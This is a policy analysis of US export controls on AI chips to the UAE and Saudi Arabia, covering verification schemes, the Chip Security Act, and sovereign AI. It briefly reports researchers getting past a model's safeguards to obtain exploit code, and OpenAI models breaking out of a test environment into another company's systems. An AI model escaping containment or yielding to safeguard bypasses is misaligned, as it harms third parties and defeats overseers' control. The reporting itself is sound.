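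G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company with past links to China, and Core42 is its cloud-computing business. Their approval lasts 270 days. Under the Federal Register text, they must apply to keep it if they do not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The rule does not define that phrase, which might mean moving the headquarters, setting up an American parent company or selling a majority stake. These would give US authorities very different amounts of control. Under a note to the list, the approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so becoming U.S. companies may not be enough without further action by BIS.

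The application route is the same one other companies in the UAE can use. The applicant asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS tells the applicant within another five days. The decision is based on US security and foreign policy interests, including how well the applicant has complied with the rules so far. Approval can cover chips, STA or both.

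BIS expects the rule to save only about 50 licence applications a year, but that number is a poor measure of the rule's importance because a single licence can cover a very large shipment.

The November 2026 rule largely kept these arrangements. Approved recipients still need no licence to import chips, and BIS presumes approval for most other applications, according to Legal 500. BIS had enforced a licence requirement for the UAE all along, though Holland & Knight lists the UAE's among the new requirements. For the strongest chips, BIS had relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, and the July rule exempted approved recipients from it only in the explanatory preamble, Mondaq notes. BIS needed a separate requirement for the UAE once it repealed the worldwide one, which is probably why the November rule contains it.

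The new data-centre control applies to approved recipients. G42 may import 10,000 H100s without a licence, but it needs one before it gives Chinese companies access to more than about 758 of them. The control also applies to Microsoft's data centres in the UAE, since WilmerHale finds no exception for sites that American companies run.

### Does dependence give control?

A partner's dependence gives Washington control only while it has something to withhold, and that depends on what American companies sold the partner. An American cloud company can close a customer's account within minutes, and a developer that keeps its model's weights in the United States can cut off a foreign user just as fast. Chips that the partner owns keep running after a cutoff, but without updates their software slowly becomes less secure and less compatible with new models, and without spare parts broken servers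 can't be repaired.

Refusing to sell new chips works even more slowly. Suppose an operator in the Gulf owns 100,000 chips and replaces a fifth of them every year. If the United States stopped all sales, the operator would still have 80,000 working chips after one year and 60,000 after two. It would fall behind competitors that were buying faster chips, which matters much more to a company training frontier AI than to a ministry running a translation service.

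BIS keeps some legal authority over chips after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the November rule requires sellers to warn buyers that a later change to restricted use will need BIS's authorization. But BIS cannot switch off a data centre in Abu Dhabi. If the operator ignores the rule and the local government does not help, the main penalty is refusing future sales.

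A buyer has reason to comply with a supplier's demand if it believes the threat behind it and would lose less by complying than by switching to another supplier. The case for wide supply requires switching to be easy before a partner builds, because otherwise the partner could not credibly turn to China, and hard afterwards, because otherwise dependence would not keep it from leaving. Both can be true, since a partner that has trained its engineers and written its software for American chips would lose more by switching. But switching becomes easier again whenever the chips wear out, because the partner then has to buy new hardware whoever makes it.

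A government that has been threatened with a cutoff has a reason to pay for a second supplier, even an inferior one, and other governments will notice the threat. Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, has already offered its products to some partner countries. A supplier's leverage works best when the supplier rarely uses it and asks for little, such as a customer list or an inspection. It is much less suited to forcing a partner to give up something it considers vital.

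Buyers made their clearest concessions so far before the chips were delivered. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the licences letting Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip designer, supply Saudi Arabia and the UAE required the buyers to match every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar in the United States. BIS also attached security conditions. This suggests that buyers will make concessions for access, but not that they will keep to the conditions once they have the chips. G42's temporary approval preserves some of the bargaining power that the United States had before delivery, because BIS can let the approval lapse without announcing a punishment. But it also gives G42 a reason to import as many chips as it can before April, and the rule does not require G42 to return them.

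### Chips that could have stayed at home

Critics of wide supply object that a chip sent to Abu Dhabi is one that an American developer cannot use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for some sales to China, addresses this concern by making exporters certify that there is enough supply in the United States and that production for China will not take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. The July rule for the UAE states that it will not compromise the building of data centres in the United States, but it does not require such certification.

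If American companies run out of electricity before they run out of chips, supporters can fairly argue that exports don't reduce American computing capacity. For example, if a developer can buy 100,000 chips but has power for only 60,000, the other 40,000 would sit unused, and a Gulf state with spare power could run them. The argument fails if chips are the scarcer input, because every chip sent abroad then leaves an American site with one fewer. The scarcer input can change from year to year, which is a reason for BIS to check supply before large sales.

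Foreign capital helps in a similar way. If an Emirati fund has to spend a billion dollars on American data centres for every billion it spends at home, that money can pay for power plants and buildings that would otherwise have been built later. But it cannot produce more chips in the short run if TSMC's factories are already full, and the two sites would then compete for the same chips. Commerce drafted a rule that would have demanded investment in the United States from any operator with 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300 chips in one country, and withdrew it in March 2026. Tom's Hardware suggests that officials disagreed about how to balance security against American influence in the world market. Supporters of wide supply had a separate reason to dislike the draft, since matching doubles the buyer's bill and makes a Chinese offer look better.

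The case also depends on who uses the chips. Eight of the ten companies that the July rule approves by name are American, and if OpenAI trains a model in Abu Dhabi, the computing power still serves an American developer. That answers part of the scarcity objection, though the chips are on another government's territory and draw on its power grid. Chips that go to the UAE's ministries or to G42 do leave the American pool, so the case for supplying them rests on the influence Washington gets in return.

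## The case for supplying partners on conditions that can be checked

Supporters of conditional supply think the United States can sell advanced chips to a partner without relying on the partner's good intentions. It would set security terms, check that the buyer keeps them, and stop sales if the buyer breaks them. In their view, the country matters less than the individual data centre, so a guarded site whose operator reports its customers could receive chips even in a country where BIS would hesitate to allow unrestricted sales. The argument holds only if Washington can detect breaches and is willing to act on them.

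### What the advocates ask for

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, give the fullest version of the case in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, written while President Trump was signing AI agreements in the Gulf. Their main concern is the number of chips. They regard exports of tens of thousands of chips over two to three years as a manageable risk. But Saudi or Emirati companies that could amass more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years would be on track to build frontier-scale data centres.

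The limit is meant to keep frontier development in the United States, and it does much less to prevent military use. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy accept that tens of thousands of chips are enough to model nuclear weapons or analyse intelligence. They doubt a stricter limit would be practical, because so many people can already rent that much computing power remotely.

They would also require buyers to cut financial ties to China and other US adversaries, remove Chinese equipment such as Huawei's, follow American cybersecurity guidance, report where the chips are, and get US permission before passing them on. Chinese customers could still rent the chips for ordinary business, but not to train advanced models or for military or intelligence work. They think banning these rentals entirely would give up the benefits of keeping Chinese customers dependent on foreign cloud services. They would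 seek limits on Gulf states' investment in China's AI and chip industries, since billions of dollars from sovereign wealth funds could speed up Chinese progress.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) focuses on how to check that buyers comply. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, first published the paper. Avellar and Grunewald consider only methods that BIS could introduce in about a year to establish where the chips are, who has bought or rented them, and what those people are doing with them. They stress that these methods detect violations but cannot by themselves enforce compliance, so BIS would still have to investigate and impose penalties.

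Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, wants conditions mainly so that trade can grow faster. In a January 2026 memo he argued that clear public standards would give chipmakers and data-centre operators the confidence to invest, and that other countries in the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia could adopt the same framework. He wants the United States to build far more computing capacity abroad to outscale China, whereas the two Carnegie researchers would use conditions to hold the total down.

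### The validated-end-user scheme for data centres

BIS had long run a validated end user programme for India and China, under which it approves end users in advance instead of licensing each shipment. In October 2024 it created a version for data centres in other countries where advanced chips needed a licence, except those under an arms embargo.

The rule in the Federal Register (2024) required an unusual amount of disclosure. An operator had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it, and describe any business with organisations on US sanctions and export-control lists. It also had to explain its network, its guards and access rules, its vetting of staff, and how it kept prohibited suppliers out. In a "technology control plan", it had to state how much computing power each use required, which inspectors could have compared with the site's records. For example,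 if an operator had said a weather-forecasting project needed 500 chips but its logs showed 5,000 in use, it would have had to explain the difference.

Besides the operator's own promises, US officials considered whether its national government had given assurances that the technology would be used safely and securely, so an interested operator had to get its government to negotiate with the Commerce and State Departments. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then reviewed the application.

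If they approved it, BIS sent the operator a letter setting out which goods it could receive and on what conditions. The conditions might include admitting US inspectors, barring people who worked for countries of concern, and capping the computing power that such countries could use. The operator could not move the chips to another site, even within the same country, unless BIS had approved that site for the same operator. It had to report to BIS every six months. BIS was also to publish the name and location of each approved data centre in its regulations, so that sellers could check who had been approved.

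In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS split the scheme into a "universal" status for large cloud companies and a "national" status. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that a company with national status could build data centres in specified places up to a specified size. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the upper limit at the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027, which would probably be about a year behind the largest sites at that time. In May 2025 BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, and in November 2026 it removed the data-centre authorization, as Holland & Knight report. The older general programme remains, according to National Law Review.

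It is unclear whether BIS ever approved a data centre under the scheme, so the conditions may never have been tested in practice. The scheme's removal also took away a model for other rules. As recently as September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald had suggested that BIS could more widely require the inventory logs that approved data centres had to keep. BIS can tell from its existing records how many chips companies have shipped to a site over time, but not how many are there now.

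The November rule relies more on sellers to vet data centres. BIS can still attach security conditions to an individual licence, as it did in the Gulf.

### The Gulf licences

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42 and to Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says that both companies could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", which could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 between them. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reports a limit of 35,000 each, or 70,000 in total.

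The Carnegie researchers count Nvidia's slightly older GB200 as about two and a half H100s. At that rate, 35,000 chips equal roughly 87,500 H100s, well below the number at which they would expect a company to approach frontier scale. Soliman also calls the sale modest, because a one-gigawatt data centre needs about 500,000 chips, but he notes that it created a legal route for much larger sales.

The government has disclosed the two buyers, the type of chip and the maximum number. It has also said that the approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS will monitor compliance. The announcement does not specify these requirements, such as which customers the companies must refuse, who may inspect the sites, and what happens after a breach. BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about the requirements when it announced the approvals, according to Pietsch,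 so some details may not have been settled.

Two months later Soliman asked Commerce to publish the requirements and to set a timetable between approval and delivery. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of a site's defences would help an intruder. But Commerce could publish the standard sites must meet without describing how any particular site meets it. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the Gulf licences are strict or whether the companies are complying.

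The July 2026 rule for the UAE makes G42's position harder to judge. G42 can now import advanced chips without a licence until April 2027, so the limit of 35,000 no longer restricts what it buys. Humain has no such exemption. It is unclear which security terms apply to the chips G42 imports without a licence.

### Microsoft and G42

Another arrangement in the UAE depends partly on an American company, Microsoft. In April 2024 it announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed a binding agreement on the secure and responsible use of AI, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

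Outsiders know the terms mainly from the parties' own descriptions. *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of G42's cloud business, Core42, cites the agreement between the governments and what he calls a "regulated technology environment" as safeguards. Core42 depends on continued access to American chips, so his account is evidence of what the company says it does, not independent confirmation that it does it.

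As an investor with a board seat at G42, Microsoft can learn things that a BIS officer visiting once a year would miss, and it can act under its own contracts without waiting for a new regulation. But Microsoft could lose some of its investment by reporting a breach, which is a reason to have someone else check as well.

### Who runs the site and holds the keys

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggest that if a few Gulf companies are to receive very large shipments, the buyers should be subsidiaries of American companies or joint ventures with them. US authorities could then hold an American company responsible for what happens at the site. They warn that this does not remove the risk of misuse, because American cloud companies also have limited knowledge of what their customers do.

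Control of a data centre can be divided, with one company owning the building, another guarding it, and a third owning the chips and deciding who can log in. BIS cited this division of roles when it split the data-centre scheme in 2025. An Emirati company could therefore own a site and supply its electricity while an American operator kept the administrator accounts and the encryption keys, the secret codes needed to read stored data.

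If a model's weights are encrypted and the operator keeps the keys outside the country, a thief who steals a storage drive cannot read the weights on it. The protection is weaker while the model is running, because the chips normally have to work with unencrypted weights, which someone with physical access and enough skill might be able to copy.

The clause requiring G42 and Core42 to "become U.S. companies" might lead to something similar. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) mentions the possibility of placing the most sensitive parts of G42 under US control with a separate board. It also cites a Bloomberg report from September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American company. Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a requirement and did not know whether to take it seriously.

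### Auditors accredited by BIS

Someone has to check compliance with all these terms. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think the agency would still be short of resources. They suggest that BIS could accredit independent auditors, much as governments rely on private accountants to examine company books. No such accreditation system exists yet.

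An auditor could pick a random sample of chips and follow their paperwork from the factory to the data centre, then visit the site to compare serial numbers with the records and check that the machines work. It could also direct a video tour remotely, or review whether a seller had properly investigated its customers. To look for hidden renting, it could examine how much computing power a cloud company had provided to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald would combine these methods, using cheap remote checks all the time and sending people when something looked wrong.

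An auditor paid by the data centre has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may not be hired again. BIS could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself, repeating some of their inspections, and withdrawing accreditation from those who miss obvious violations. But these safeguards would use some of the staff time that the system is supposed to save.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make some form of checking compulsory. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By December it was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed people who said that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence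 bill and that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

The Act's supporters in the House describe it as a mandate for location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, but ZDNet Korea reports that it does not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch. These accounts differ because the committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would require a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether somebody has diverted an exported chip, but would let the Commerce Department accept several kinds, including periodic inspections of the buyer's site. The strictest option is for the chip itself to signal its location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately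 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that statements by the companies themselves might also be enough. The law's strictness would therefore depend largely on Commerce.

Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects to this delay. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an operator that knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment before they arrive. Chip companies would also have to report credible information about diversion. The Commerce Secretary could waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

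Industry's main objection, that tracking chips may not be feasible, has weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. But in December, Nvidia announced that it would require customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track processors' locations for US government audits. At least one form of location tracking is evidently available, though its availability does not show how hard it is to deceive.

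### What the conditions cover

The table compares the conditions with the five routes to harm.

| Route to harm | Conditions that address it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion of chips | Location checks, inventories, inspections, US permission before resale | Chips that disappear before installation |
| Renting by a rival | Customer lists, ownership checks, caps on computing power, audits of cloud companies | Customers that hide whom they work for |
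| Theft of weights or know-how | Cybersecurity standards, staff vetting, American control of keys | Manufacturing know-how at foundries |
| Harm by the partner itself | Government assurances, limits on use, an American operator | Secret government use, publication of weights |
| Change of sides, seizure or attack | Staged deliveries, withdrawal of supply | Chips already installed, and chip factories |

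A condition can block one route to the chips without affecting another. A chip that reports its location every hour will show that it is still in Riyadh even while a Chinese company rents it to train a model. The Chip Security Act would therefore do little to prevent such rentals unless Commerce chose a mechanism that also examined customers.

Harm by the partner itself is harder to prevent by agreement, because the government that gives the assurances may also break them. An American operator might notice that a ministry was using far more computing power than it had declared, but would be less likely to discover that an approved translation service was also processing intercepted calls.

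The conditions are only terms for buying chips, so none of them prevents an invasion, a missile strike or the theft of a foundry's methods.

### If the partner stops complying

A partner could ignore the terms once it has the chips. The advocates' main answer is to make future supply depend on compliance. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy consider the threat to refuse future licences the strongest tool the United States has, because AI chips need replacing after three to five years. They advise against any deal in which Washington could not rely on the partner for the information it needs to detect a breach, or would lack the leverage to cut off supply.

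Staged deliveries limit how much a partner can gain by cheating, but only if a check comes before each delivery. Suppose an operator receives 10,000 chips every three months and reports to BIS every six. If it starts serving a forbidden customer just after one report, BIS may not find out until the next, and another 20,000 chips could arrive in the meantime. BIS could inspect the site before each delivery or make deliveries less frequent, but either would cause the kind of delay that Soliman warns about, since chips lose much of their commercial value when the next generation appears.

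An American operator can cut off access faster, especially if it holds the keys. This works best if the people and systems needed to cut off access are outside the partner country, because the host government could order local staff to keep the site running.

The United States also has to be willing to carry out the threat. EnterpriseAM points out that the UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and hosts US military bases that have become more important during the war with Iran. A breakdown in relations might also hurt American companies that operate there. Washington would probably negotiate over a minor breach rather than end all sales, and an operator that expected this could risk one. Withholding a single delivery would be a more believable penalty, but BIS gave up part of that option when it let G42 import chips without individual licences.

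The conditions also have a drawback for the partner. According to EnterpriseAM, if Washington insists on the ownership clause, Emirati leaders will have to choose between keeping control of G42 and letting it become an American company to secure its supply of advanced chips. The second option would give the United States the control it wants over the chips but damage the UAE's claim that a company from outside the United States and China can be a major force in AI.

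## The partner countries' case for independent capability

Many partner governments see dependence on the United States as itself a security risk. If a country's hospitals, power companies and security services run on foreign models and chips, another government can cut off their access without that country's consent. These partners therefore want some AI capability that nobody abroad can switch off, which they call sovereign AI. They regard it as a defensive measure and reject the idea that it threatens the United States.

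In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) base their case for independent capability on cyber defence. Attackers can misuse commercial AI models through ordinary accounts, or download open-weight models and remove the safeguards. If the United States cut off an ally's access, the ally's defenders would lose the best models, while attackers would keep models that are nearly as good. Evidence that this exposure already matters is limited. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations, but nobody has independently verified how well the campaign worked. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software, but they expect the exposure to grow as models improve.

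Governments and developers were arguing for independent AI capability well before the summer of 2026. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* quotes Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, crediting his government with boosting "the technological independence of Spain and Europe". SK Telecom, which leads a South Korean consortium, says it built its A.X K1 model partly to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models".

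The case made in the Gulf is less about independence. Abu Dhabi seems to want secure access to American technology more than independence from it. CNAS quotes the American contractors on Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud, who stress keeping government data inside the emirate. Talal Al Kaissi of Core42 cites the agreement between the US and Emirati governments as a safeguard.

### The order that shut down Fable and Mythos

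Until June 2026 the US government had never used export controls to cut off access to a running AI model. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

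The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports an official saying that the administration had spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes and would not describe the threat. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

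The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code, though the company had an obvious interest in that result.

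Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but says it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. The company said the directive did not follow such a process. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the directive before Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it and said the law did not require them to.

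Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped Mythos's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide the next day, with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. Mythos returned to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners.

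Allied users therefore went without Fable for nearly three weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses relying on the models had to stop mid-task, and that customers using them through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, usually with no claim under their contracts. The practical damage was probably limited, since Fable had been public for only three days, older Claude models still worked, and American users lost it too. Access became unequal afterwards, when American organisations were the first to regain Mythos, the version meant for cyber defenders. British users lost Fable even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test its safeguards before the launch.

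### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers behind the order. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets the agency tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. BIS has sent such private "is-informed" letters for years, but according to Mayer Brown, it had never used the military-intelligence ground to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

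It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS regulations treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce might reply that a rival can train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. But the same regulations exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

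These doubts give partner governments little reassurance, because the order took effect within five hours, too soon for any court to rule. Kessler also warned in July that BIS could restrict the models of other developers that did not follow a June executive order, which asks developers to show new models to the government before release.

### The reaction abroad

At the G7 summit a few days later, French President Emmanuel Macron urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access, Newsday reports. The French telecoms company Orange said Europe needed an AI service under its own control that nobody could shut down "on a whim", according to ARY News' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France*. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a further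 step towards normalising cut-offs of foreign services.

The order strengthened an existing trend. In February, CNAS (2026) had written that many countries were hedging against the chance that Washington would change the rules or use their dependence as leverage. By April, its index covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, as one of the index's authors notes in Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*.

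### Levels of sovereignty

"Sovereign AI" can mean anything from keeping medical records in the country to making chips, and the costs differ enormously. The cost figures below are order-of-magnitude estimates from Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Level | What the state controls | Indicative cost | What others can still withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Who may store, read and train on the country's data | Modest, mostly legal and administrative work | Models and chips |
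| Deployment | Which AI systems public bodies use, with staff able to test them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Models and chips |
| Running a model | Stored weights and the data centre that runs them | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Newer models, new chips |
| Training a model | The model's contents and abilities | A few million dollars to adapt an open-weight model; over $1 billion for a single frontier run by 2027 | New chips |
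| Making chips | Factories, machines and materials | No estimate; no state controls the whole chain | Foreign machines and materials |

Most states can afford the first three levels. Running a model domestically gives real protection, because much defensive work, such as sorting security logs or deciding which flaws to patch first, does not need the newest model. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) similarly concludes from the cases of India and the UAE that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they need not depend on the United States or China.

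A wealthy middle power can also train a respectable model from scratch. SK Telecom used about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, to train A.X K1. The model has 519 billion parameters, another word for weights, but uses only 33 billion of them for each token. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 33 × 10⁹ × 10 × 10¹² ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a tenth of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, but algorithms have improved enough since 2023 that the Korean model may match GPT-4. The main training run took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200s.

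Frontier capability is much harder to reach. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, while Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI capacity, draws about five megawatts. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a determined state can always build last year's model, but that no country outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. Britain does not claim in its plans to be on such a path, and is paying for public computing, testing and a national open-weight model.

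The CNAS index shows a similar pattern elsewhere. Its August update counted 184 projects in 67 countries, of which 59 per cent were infrastructure, such as data centres and supercomputers, 32 per cent were models and 9 per cent were data. Ten countries account for about 90 per cent of disclosed investment, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. The investment totals mix money already spent with announced plans, so they are a poor guide to what exists. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), 40 per cent of the countries back only one project.

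### Sharing computers and securing access

Small countries can share the cost of a large computer. At Woodward and Rogoyski's prices, twenty governments could buy a 100,000-chip cluster for about $200 million each. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" of that size, although a single American site, Colossus 2, already has about 550,000 chips. On a much smaller scale, the University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for a computing centre that it wants to open to at least five African institutions.

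Sharing a computer creates a smaller version of the original problem, because the member that hosts it controls its electricity. Members would also have to agree in advance who gets priority in an emergency, because countries hit by the same cyberattack would all want to use the computer at once.

Partners could seek treaties that guarantee access to models they cannot build. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and remedies if the supplier breaks its commitments. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that G7 leaders discussed access through "trusted partners" five days after the June order.

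A guarantee would be least reliable in a crisis, when Washington could cite national security to override it. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States, though an ally for decades, could deny it GPS in a crisis. A limited promise would still be worth having. Thirty days' notice would have given a ministry using Fable time to move to another model.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

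A government that has stored an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it whatever the developer or the developer's government decides. Of the 25 national model projects with a disclosed base model, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. CNAS finds that projects in six countries have used Chinese models. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE have used Alibaba's Qwen, and the Chinese company 01.AI helped Kazakhstan build its national model.

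Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so their models are the obvious fallback if an American service becomes unavailable. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says that the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, though they are well short of Mythos. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, still trails the leading closed models in government tests of cyber skills.

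A government that falls back on open weights also needs enough chips to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100s and leave no room for running the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. The future supply of open-weight models is also uncertain. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing their next models, and in July there were reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep lawfully obtained weights in their own countries, with enough chips to run them, because a download site can close as easily as an online service.

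They would combine this with at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and regular practice in switching between them. Two American suppliers would be little help against an order that covered both. Woodward and Rogoyski note that a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly directs the country's national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

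### Sovereign systems on American chips

One objection is that most sovereign AI still depends on the United States. More than three-fifths of the national projects in the index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a country that builds data centres to avoid American cloud companies only shifts its dependence to another layer of American technology. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August, but some of these may have undisclosed partners.

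Partners can reply that the kind of dependence matters because it determines how much time they have to respond to a cutoff. Anthropic's users lost Fable in an evening, whereas a refusal to sell new chips takes years to have its full effect, which leaves time to negotiate or find another supplier.

This reply works only if the country also runs the site. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion sovereign cloud keeps government data in the emirate, but the American company Oracle operates it. Washington could try to stop the service by issuing an order to Oracle, without taking any action against the chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan could respond to such an order by using their leverage over chipmaking, but few partners have anything comparable.

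### The risk from more developers

The other objection is that each new developer adds a place from which someone can steal a dangerous model, and a team that might publish one. Much sovereign AI adds no new developer, as when a ministry runs a stored copy of Llama. In June 2026, CNAS counted 21 projects to train models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. All the models are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. One is Switzerland's Apertus, which the canton of Ticino adapted to translate confidential documents. It does this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

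The lag becomes less reassuring over time. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. On that trend, a model that costs $1 billion in computing to train today would cost about $125 million in two years, which several middle powers could afford. The leaders would have better models by then, but a model that can help someone attack a power grid is no less dangerous because better ones exist.

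Partners can fairly argue that limiting AI development to a few developers is not safe either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. New developers could make the same mistakes, probably with fewer specialists to catch them. Woodward and Rogoyski think a country with limited money would almost certainly get more protection today from better basic security for critical infrastructure than from training a model.

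## How much computing power reaches rivals through partner countries?

Chinese companies get computing power through partner countries mainly by buying smuggled chips and by renting chips abroad. US law generally allowed such renting until November 2026. Commentators often add the two together and include unproven allegations. Chips that a newspaper counts as missing may have been smuggled, rented out or stored in a warehouse.

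Smuggled chips and rented computing power also carry different risks. The owner of a smuggled chip can use it for military work without an outsider noticing, whereas the operator of a partner's data centre can close the account of a customer who rents computing power.

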